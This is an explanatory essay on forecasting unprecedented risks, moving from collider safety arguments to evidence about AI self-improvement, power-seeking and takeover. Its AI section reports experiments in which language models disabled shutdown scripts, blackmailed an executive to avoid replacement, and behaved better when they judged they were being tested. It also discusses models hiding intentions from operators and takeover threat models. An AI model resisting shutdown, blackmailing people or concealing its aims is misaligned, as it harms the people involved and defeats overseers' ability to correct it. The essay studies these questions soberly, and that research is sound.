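Their main example is the particle collider. Before physicists switched on two large ones, some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same. Suppose a safety report puts the risk of such a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that one in a thousand such reports has a serious flaw, and that the risk in those cases is one in 10,000.

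In ten billion such cases, the report would be flawed in ten million, and 1,000 of those would end in disaster. The report would be sound in the rest, and about 10 of those would end in disaster. The total is 1,010 disasters, or about one in ten million cases, which is a hundred times the figure in the report. The chance of a flaw accounts for 99 percent of that risk.

Ord and colleagues put the risk at one in a thousand if a report is flawed, which raises the total risk to about one in a million. A lower estimate in the report itself would hardly change that total. According to the legal article *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at an Oxford conference. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

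### How often are arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into three kinds. The background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing that radioactivity heats it. The model may leave something out, as when the Castle Bravo designers left out lithium-7. Someone may also miscalculate. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Suppose a forecaster gives the theory a 95 percent chance of being adequate, the model a 90 percent chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculation a 99 percent chance of being correct. The whole argument then has an 85 percent chance of being sound.

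The available error rates give only a rough guide. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but by one estimate they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a mistake can kill. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11 percent of statistical results, though most came from rounding or copying and many may have been harmless.

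One collider argument did turn out to have a flaw. A 1999 analysis put the risk of a dangerous strangelet at less than two in a billion for each year that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider ran. The argument took about 30 steps, so even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake. It relied partly on the observation that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. Five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is subject to the same selection effect as the evolution of human intelligence, since we would observe either one however unlikely it was.

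Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. Experts had overlooked a flaw in an important safety argument, but its conclusion held, so a flawed argument for safety need not mean much danger. The formula depends on the risk when the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues agree is the hardest part to estimate.

People trying to be modest can easily set the starting probability of a disaster too high. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years. He thinks 1 percent would be overconfident, so he says 5 percent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Someone who discovers that an argument is unsound should return to the probability she would have given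 without it, which is very low for most imaginable disasters.

Independent arguments reduce the problem further. Mangano later co-wrote a report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider that gave three reasons to think they would be safe. The first was that any black holes would quickly decay. The second was that if they didn't decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. The third was that if they also lost their charge, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. A shared mistake about gravity would raise that chance.

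Ord and colleagues point out that the formula also applies to their paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's one-in-a-billion figure at face value, and a 10 percent chance that one in a million is right, the combined risk is still about one in ten million.

### Mixing a theory with a record

In the collider example the theory predicted safety, so the chance of error raised the estimate. Theories about new technologies often predict something dramatic that the record makes look unlikely. Suppose a theory gives an event an 80 percent chance, and the record suggests 1 percent. If the forecaster trusts the theory with weight *w*, and uses the record when the theory is wrong, the same formula gives

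probability = *w* × 80% + (1 − *w*) × 1%

| Weight on the theory | Probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 2% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 40.5% |

Even a theory that is probably wrong can account for most of the forecast. At a weight of 10 percent, the theory contributes 8 of the forecast's 8.9 percentage points, so a sceptic who gives it a one-in-ten chance of being right can't use the base rate alone.

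But this also makes the method easy to abuse. If somebody invents ten theories that each give the event an 80 percent chance, and the forecaster gives each a weight of 2 percent, her forecast rises from 1 percent to 16.8 percent. Theories that predict the event won't happen can't balance them, because they can only pull the forecast down from 1 percent towards zero. The weights of all the theories anyone might propose can add up to no more than 100 percent, so most must get almost nothing. This is a better defence of Hanson's demand for vetting than the idea that untested theories count for nothing.

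No formula supplies the weight for a particular theory, although several facts bear on it:

- how often theories with similar support have turned out right
- whether the people who built this one have a good record of scored predictions
- how far the new case is from the conditions in which anyone tested its parts
- how many capable people have looked for mistakes and rivals

The last fact counts for more if some of those people wanted to find a mistake. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team estimate a risk and another try to find flaws in the estimate.

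The probability a forecaster first gives a theory would hardly matter if plenty of evidence came later. If one forecaster starts at 2 percent and another at 10, evidence that is a thousand times as probable if the theory is right as if it is wrong takes them to 95 and 99 percent. Evidence that is only five times as probable leaves them at 9 and 36 percent. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) note that prior probabilities matter unusually much in this field because there is so little evidence to correct them.

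When evidence is sparse, people are also tempted to count it twice. Suppose a theory starts at 2 percent, and the rise of humans is five times as likely if the theory is true as if its rivals are. That evidence raises the theory to 9 percent. A forecaster who has already made this adjustment, and then cites human evolution as fresh evidence, multiplies the odds by five again and reaches 34 percent without having learned anything new.

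Sceptics can also count the same evidence twice. Seventy years without human-level AI lower the base rate for the next decade. A forecaster who also uses those years as evidence that theories predicting AI tend to fail counts them twice, unless the theories predicted success within that time. The 1 percent in the formula should be the chance of the event if this theory is wrong. That chance may be lower than a base rate that already allows for the theory being right.

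### Long chains and separate routes

Critics often attack a theory by breaking its conclusion into steps. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each stage, or 1.6 percent overall, which he rounded to 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination.

titotal explains that Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring the connections between the stages. A candidate who survives the first stage is probably stronger than he looked, so he should do better in the rest. If his chance is 50 percent at the first stage but 80 percent at each later one, his chance of surviving them all is about 16 percent.

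When an estimate is the product of several probabilities, their errors also multiply. If each of six probabilities is too low by a factor of two, the final answer is too low by a factor of 64. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker catches the virus and it then escapes control, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

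Defenders of a dramatic forecast often reply, as Yudkowsky did, that it is *disjunctive*, meaning that only one of several routes has to work. This can be a good answer. A route that needs six steps, each 50 percent likely, has a 1.6 percent chance of success. With five such routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 7.6 percent, provided they don't share an assumption.

The critic's own forecast usually has steps too. For example, AI will change the world slowly only if researchers don't find much better methods or something else limits the use of what they build. If the critic divides only the other side's forecast into many doubtful steps, that forecast will look improbable even if it is true. It is fairer to write out the steps of both forecasts in similar detail and check that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100 percent.

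### When the exact weight matters

Many people would therefore rather state a range than a single number. If the theory in the table deserves a weight between 2 and 10 percent, the probability is between 2.6 and 8.9 percent, and giving only the midpoint would hide how little supports it. Some ranges are nearly useless. Beard and colleagues quote a researcher who could say only that the chance of a very large solar storm was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Choosing the ends of a range also takes judgment, and someone still has to decide what to do with the result.

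The decision may turn out to be the same across the whole range. Suppose the event would cause £100 million of damage, and a precaution would prevent all of it. A planner who wants to minimise the average loss should take the precaution if the probability of the event is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the damage. Setting the mixed forecast equal to that threshold gives the weight at which she breaks even:

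break-even weight = (cost ÷ damage − 0.01) ÷ 0.79

The 0.79 is the gap between the theory's 80 percent and the record's 1 percent.

| Cost of the precaution | Probability needed | Break-even weight | Decision if the weight is 2–10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.5 million | 1.5% | 0.6% | Take the precaution |
| £5 million | 5% | 5.1% | Depends on the weight |
| £20 million | 20% | 24% | Do without it |

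Two planners who give the theory weights of 2 and 10 percent would make the same decisions in the first and last rows. A precaution that costs less than £1 million is justified by the record alone, and one that costs more than £80 million isn't justified even by complete trust in the theory. These limits assume that the precaution prevents all the damage. If the £5 million precaution prevents only half, the break-even weight rises to 11.4 percent, and neither planner should buy it.

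Ord and colleagues did a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of destroying the planet would then have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody could claim a figure that low without a further argument, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the existing report.

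The earlier collider figures fall on both sides of that limit. A risk of one in ten million means about 650 expected deaths, and one in a million means about 6,500. They differ only in whether the risk if there is a flaw is taken to be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, so the decision here depends on a number that nobody knows how to estimate.

Even when the possible loss is this large, the formula doesn't forbid every action that could conceivably cause it. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues answer that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to do so. The two risks therefore cancel, unless there is a specific reason to fear one choice more than the other. A precaution can also have dangers of its own, and a planner has to put those through the same calculation before comparing the two choices.

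If the answer still falls within the disputed range, as in the middle row of the table, it may be worth paying to test part of the theory first. Suppose the planner's best single weight is 6 percent, which is barely enough for her to buy the £5 million precaution. A test that could lower the weight to 2 percent might save her the money. In the top row, she would still buy the precaution at 2 percent, so the same result would not change her decision.

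## What do present AI systems show about theories written before them?

Since 2008, researchers have built and studied thousands of AI systems, which can serve as tests of older theories. But much of what people now cite as evidence about AI was likely under every theory in the dispute, so it favours none of them. Before paying for a test, a planner should therefore ask whether the theories she is choosing between predict different results.

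Three theories can be compared with this kind of evidence. According to the first, AI that improves AI will cause an intelligence explosion. According to the second, AI systems with many different aims will resist interference. According to the third, AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

In their debate about the intelligence explosion, Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about smaller questions, and some of these now have answers. In 2023 an online reviewer went through the roughly 700 pages of the collected debate and scored the predictions that could be checked against strong evidence. For each one, the reviewer asked whether the next fifteen years would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky.

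| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, lead to capable AI? | Almost certainly not | It is promising | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of scanned brains? | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
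| Do improvements to one system carry over to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters more, better algorithms or more computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. But the advances that followed relied on much larger machines, and the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020.

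The reviewer left two further questions open. One was whether AI would need the knowledge people have accumulated. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as support for his view that it wouldn't. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly like this. Language models, which are much more general, learn from enormous amounts of human writing. The other question was whether a simple design would work across many subjects. Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson that it would, since humans can design cars without a part of the brain for doing so. The reviewer searched the text for this argument and couldn't find it.

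The reviewer thought Hanson had done slightly better overall, but said that weighting the questions differently could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. Commenters disputed several verdicts. On sharing, one said that developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Another replied that researchers can combine some networks by averaging their internal settings, but a third pointed out that this requires networks that began their training together. On computing power, a commenter thought that sending modern research papers back to 2008 would have helped more than sending modern chips. Another thought the reviewer had been too kind to Hanson, whose enthusiasm for Cyc suggests he expected AI to need a great deal of hand-built knowledge.

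The two questions about sharing are similar enough that they could fairly count as one, which would make the score two each. The reviewer also concluded that Hanson's policy of relying on vetted abstractions had held up well. Four or five connected questions are too few to support that conclusion, especially when informed readers still disagree about the answers.

None of these questions is about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but the one about computing power bears on what it would look like. A system that needs huge numbers of chips can't quietly become far more capable in somebody's basement, because it first has to buy, rent or steal hardware. The evidence therefore counts against the sudden, local explosion Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008, but much less against one spread across a large company or a whole industry.

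Yudkowsky drew a different lesson. In a written exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn in 2021, he said that AI based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued for in 2008. He took this as a reminder that reality can be more extreme than the part of his theory he is sure of. That is a fair warning against assuming that surprises will always mean slower progress. But the surprise does little to support his theory of intelligence explosions, since he had not expected progress to come this way.

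### AI doing AI research

Evidence about the explosion itself has to come from AI systems that help build other AI systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now publishes a measure of how much AI contributes to its research and development. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the company's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level on less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and on 26 percent by August. It had not reached AL5 in any area the company measured.

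Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge work done by AI could introduce errors.

Even if the figures are exactly right, they don't support an explosion over its main rival, because both theories expect the share of work led by AI to rise. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* sets out the rival theory, predicting that AI models will become central to building their successors but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. As developers add more agents and computing power, more of the effort goes into repetition. The two theories differ over how much AI will speed up the research.

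The amount of code engineers produce is also a poor guide to how fast their projects move. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. But people still have to check that code, and The Decoder reports that human review has become the bottleneck. In an invented example, if writing code took half of a project's time and became eight times as fast while everything else stayed the same, the project would take 56 percent of the original time, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

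Companies can ask their researchers how much faster they work with AI, but people judge this badly. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI research could accelerate greatly before it is fully automated.

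### How strong is the feedback?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out how much AI would have to speed up research for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. The paper calls this *self-sustaining acceleration* and reserves "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's sum that ended after 36 months. I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce an explosion. In the paper's model it might not, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them.

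The model has a loop with three links, and progress sustains itself if their product is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 percent change in another. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into a single score.

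Suppose researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, so that training a model to a given standard takes half as much computing power. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that this raises the index by about 4.5 points. They also estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each been tripling every year, so doubling efficiency again takes about twice as much effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those 4.5 points make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15 percent more productive per point.

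Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold of 15 percent per point with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that a later model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and reaching 15 percent would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

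The conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research output also rises by less than engineers' speed-up, because research needs computing power as well as labour. Both points weaken the feedback, but another estimate they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year, counting every stage of building a model. If research effort still only triples, each unit of effort achieves about twice as much, and the threshold falls to about 7 percent.

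| Reported gain over 16 points | Gain per point | If algorithms improve 3 times a year (threshold 15%) | If algorithms improve 10 times a year (threshold 7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | Below | Below |
| 2 times | 4% | Below | Below |
| 4 times | 9% | Below | Above |

So two of the published estimates, taken together, would reverse the conclusion. Faster growth in research effort would push the threshold back up, and there is some sign of such growth. OpenAI, another AI company, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The latest models may also add more to research per point than earlier ones did, and an average over 16 points can hide such an increase.

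Feedback below the threshold for an explosion can still increase the total gain substantially. At 9 percent per point, the loop has about three fifths of the strength needed for an explosion. If each improvement led to another three fifths as large, an initial improvement of 1 would be followed by 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on, for a total of 2.5. AI would then have made the total gain two and a half times as large. If each improvement led to another nine tenths as large, the total would be 10.

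*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for disease. When the number is above 1, improvements amplify each other. This amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid without it. The pace of progress in 2026 is therefore weak evidence for or against an explosion. A forecaster needs to measure how much each step in the self-improvement loop contributes to the next.

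The links may also weaken as AI improves. Suppose two stages of training each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no computing power at all, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary burst a growth spurt. They also think AI may advance quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, but much more slowly at tasks that need judgment. AI might speed up in this way and still have little effect on the wider economy.

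In the simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces explosive growth within six years. This is consistent with the estimate of weak feedback today, which comes from another paper Basil Halperin co-wrote, because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which no one has achieved yet.

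The most uncertain link is how much an increase in capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, according to a note on the Cunningham paper from METR (2026). The note's writers, two of the paper's authors, say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could measure this link by giving randomly chosen research teams a newer or an older model and comparing their progress. If the gain per point kept rising through several generations of models and passed the threshold, that would be considerable support for the explosion theory. If the gain stayed flat or fell while AI led more and more of the work, that would favour the lossy account.

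### Do AI systems resist interference?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same things. A system designed to play chess and one designed to cure a disease could both use more computing power, and neither can reach its goal after someone switches it off. Omohundro therefore expected sufficiently capable systems to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers prevented it. Philosophers call these shared means *instrumental goals*. In 2008 no AI system could plan well enough to test the idea.

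Several experiments in 2025 tried to test earlier theories on present AI systems. In one, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown so that they could finish, even when instructed not to interfere. With the most extreme combination of model and instructions, this happened in 97 percent of runs. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, including how clearly they required the model to allow the shutdown and whether they suggested that its survival was at stake.

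Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind studied an earlier version of this experiment and thought the models resisted shutdown because it was unclear which instruction took priority. When they stated plainly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. That result fits instruction-following better than self-preservation. But Palisade's later experiments found some resistance even under quite explicit instructions, so unclear priorities may not explain every case.

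In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave 16 models the role of email assistant at an invented company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and also found compromising information about him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure does not measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use. In control versions with no threat to the model and no conflict with its assigned goal, none of the models misbehaved.

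The controls make this experiment informative because they test Omohundro's prediction that the behaviour should appear when something threatens a system's goal and disappear when nothing does. The results matched that prediction, but a rival explanation predicts the same pattern. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many stories about threatened machines that fight back, and a model continuing such a story would also misbehave only when the scenario contained a threat. Even a rate of 96 percent therefore does little to separate the two explanations.

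Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Many early reports of those attempts were enthusiastic. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of Nim, a chimpanzee his own team had taught to sign, and concluded that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying scheming similarly rely on striking anecdotes, attribute human motives too readily and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for.

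This criticism fits some experiments better than others. It applies to a single alarming transcript much as it does to a single clever sentence from an ape, but an experiment that runs a scenario hundreds of times, with and without a threat, is closer to what the critics want. One can also reply that the motive may matter less for safety than the behaviour, since a model that blackmails someone while imitating a story has still blackmailed someone. The motive matters a great deal for forecasting, however. If the behaviour comes from stories, developers might remove it by changing the training data, whereas if it comes from planning towards a goal, it should grow stronger as systems become better at planning.

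A better test of Omohundro's theory would give models many unrelated tasks, avoid dramatic language, and state clearly that people may stop the work at any time. It would also include cases where a shutdown helps the model complete its task. A model that plans to complete its task should then allow the shutdown, while one acting out a story about survival might still resist. The theory would gain support if models kept interfering with shutdowns despite clear instructions, and did so more as their planning ability increased. It would lose some support if the interference appeared only with certain phrases or faded in more capable models, although a capable model might also hide what it was doing.

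### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the third and newest theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Chatbots were already widely used by then, so the theory had some evidence to fit from the start. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Invention may be fast, but they expect adoption to take decades because firms have to reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Factories similarly took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

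So far, AI's measured effects on firms are small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and others of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

The normal technology theory predicts this survey result, but other theories predict much the same. Someone who expects a sudden explosion would also expect most firms to notice little until it arrived. Suppose, with invented figures, that the result had a 90 percent probability under the normal technology theory and a 70 percent probability under the explosion theory. It would then favour the normal technology theory by only about 1.3 to 1. The survey is stronger evidence against the prediction that the chatbots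 of 2023 would transform most firms within three years.

Surveys of executives may also miss some of the benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The researchers found that chatbots were worth considerably more to their users than the revenue they brought in, and little of that value would appear in a firm's accounts.

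There is some evidence for the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. According to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues quote, at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Adoption was much faster in Anthropic's own research, where the share of work led by Claude rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. But AI is unusually easy to adopt at an AI company, because the staff build the tools and need no regulator's approval to use them for writing code.

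The two theories disagree most about what happens after AI becomes able to do a job. If most accounting firms still work in much the same way ten years after an AI system can reliably do most of an accountant's work, the normal technology theory will have been largely right. If hospitals, banks and builders reorganise within two or three years of getting capable systems, it will have been wrong, even without an intelligence explosion. Repeated surveys of the same firms could gradually show which is happening, provided they also recorded what the available systems could do.

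### One decisive case or many near ones?

All of this evidence comes from systems that people can still switch off. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that such evidence may be of little help with the most important case, a system able to overpower humanity. Developers have to make a system safe before it gains that ability, using methods that keep working afterward. Nobody can safely test this transition in advance, because a system that cannot take over is in a different position from one that can, and a capable system would detect the difference.

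Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI system before it is powerful enough to take over to testing a colleague called Bob before making him the dictator of a country. You could make Bob the pretend dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still overrule him, so his good behaviour would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers might try to make an AI system believe that it has a real opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers would need a theory of how the system thinks to know whether the imitation was good enough, and that nobody has been able to test such a theory on a system that powerful.

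Critics doubt that the change has to be so sharp. One pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a difference in conditions doesn't show that a method will fail. An alignment researcher argued that Bob would not go straight from a pretend town to a real country. Many generations of Bobs would first do an intern's work, then manage others, and perhaps later govern a real town and a province. For all of them to seem helpful until the last moment, they would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thought a series of increasingly large failures was much more likely.

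Defenders of the original argument had two replies. A company under commercial pressure may patch each failure just well enough to keep selling the product, which leaves problems that are harder to detect in the next generation. And even if every failure leads to a real improvement, nobody will have tested the improved methods on a system that can take over before the first one is built.

A calculation shows what the near cases can and cannot do. Suppose that ten generations of AI systems have behaved well. If the next resembles them, Laplace's rule gives it 1 chance in 12 of failing, or about 8 percent. Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the next step is different in kind, so that the record is irrelevant and failure is as likely as not. (Both of these last figures are invented.)

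| Generations that behaved well | Chance of failure if the next is similar | Overall chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 21% |
| 100 | 1% | 16% |

After ten successes, ninety more would lower the overall risk by only 5 percentage points, because most of the risk comes from the chance that the next step is different. Evidence that cut this chance from 30 percent to 10 percent would lower the overall risk from 21 percent to 12.5 percent. Researchers who want to rely on near cases should therefore spend much of their effort finding out whether results carry over from one generation to the next.

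Researchers can now test, on a small scale, whether experience with weaker AI models helps predict how stronger ones will behave. Before a company releases a more capable model or gives an existing one more freedom, its researchers could write down how often they expect each kind of misbehaviour. If predictions based on weaker models stayed accurate through large changes in ability and opportunity, the case for gradual learning would become stronger. It would become weaker if a safety method worked for five generations and failed without warning on the sixth, or if systems behaved worse whenever they believed nobody was testing them.

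The blackmail experiment hints at that last result. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about those runs may explain part of the difference. The gap is still a good reason not to assume that a model behaves the same way elsewhere as it does in a test it recognises.

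Good behaviour is the hardest to interpret, because an AI system may be hiding its intentions. In his 2021 exchange with Tallinn, Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a system would at first plot openly against its operators, and only later realise that it should hide this. When the visible plotting stopped, he expected the operators to conclude that their latest safety training had worked. Successful training would look the same from the outside, so researchers would need other evidence to distinguish it from concealment, such as a reliable way to read what the system is computing.

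One commenter who shares Yudkowsky's worry said they would be less concerned if current models scored close to zero on tests of harmful behaviour within their abilities, or if researchers could completely explain the workings of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. The commenter said such results would probably not change their overall view but would make the optimists' plan more believable. Another commenter warned that companies pushing failure rates towards zero might only be teaching models to fail less visibly.

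Developers also have some control over how much the decisive case will differ from earlier ones. They can raise a system's abilities in small steps, give it new powers one at a time, and wait for results before going further. Smaller steps make each new system more like the last one tested, so past results are stronger evidence about how it will behave. But working this way takes time, which is hard to find when companies are racing each other, and some step would still be unfamiliar.

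## How do forecasters put numbers on unprecedented events, and how good are the numbers?

A government deciding whether to slow such a race would like to know how likely a disaster is. Forecasters mostly estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by extending a trend, modelling the causes, splitting the question into steps or pooling many people's judgements. They often combine these methods, and some start from a prior probability like those given by Laplace's rule.

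### Extending a trend

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster picks something measurable that is connected with the event, fits a curve to its past values and decides what level would count as the event. METR, for example, measures the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that the growth may be speeding up. (They wrote their review for RAND, a research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text and the researchers checked it.)

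Suppose a system can do ten-hour tasks, and a forecaster wants to know when one will manage a month of work, or 160 hours. Task length must double four times, which takes 28 months at the old pace of seven months per doubling and 16 months if each doubling takes only four. This arithmetic is much easier than judging whether a system that can finish a month-long software task could also run a laboratory, or whether developers have trained it to do well on this kind of test.

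A forecaster can also extend a pattern from small events to large ones. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found that the deaths followed a *power law*, in which every tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. titotal extended this pattern to the whole human population and estimated a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause human extinction in the next fifty years. He advises readers not to take this estimate seriously. The pattern held over about three powers of ten, and he had to extend it over another seven. The power law's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the fifty years of data, and over seven powers of ten that difference changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

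### Models with explicit parameters

A causal model connects several quantities with a set of rules. The best-known one for AI is Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain does and how much it might take to train an AI system to match the brain. She then projected when cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms would make that training feasible. Her median date was about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that a later analysis, which put newer trends into models of this kind, got a central estimate of around 2030.

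Estimates of how much computation the brain performs differ by several powers of ten, but the effect on a forecast's date depends on how fast computing power grows. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown at least fourfold a year since 2010. At fourfold a year, an error of six powers of ten moves the date by ten years. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the same error would move it by forty years.

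Anyone can check this because Cotra wrote down her assumptions. A critic who rejects one can change it and recalculate. But Sarma and colleagues found that no independent team had systematically replicated her model or tried to break it.

### One step at a time

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked how likely it is that AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He split the question into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

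| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems that plan become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
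| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent, and a year later said his estimate had risen above 10 percent. The table makes it easy to find the source of a disagreement. For example, someone who accepts every probability except the third, and puts that one at 4 percent, ends up at about 0.5 percent overall.

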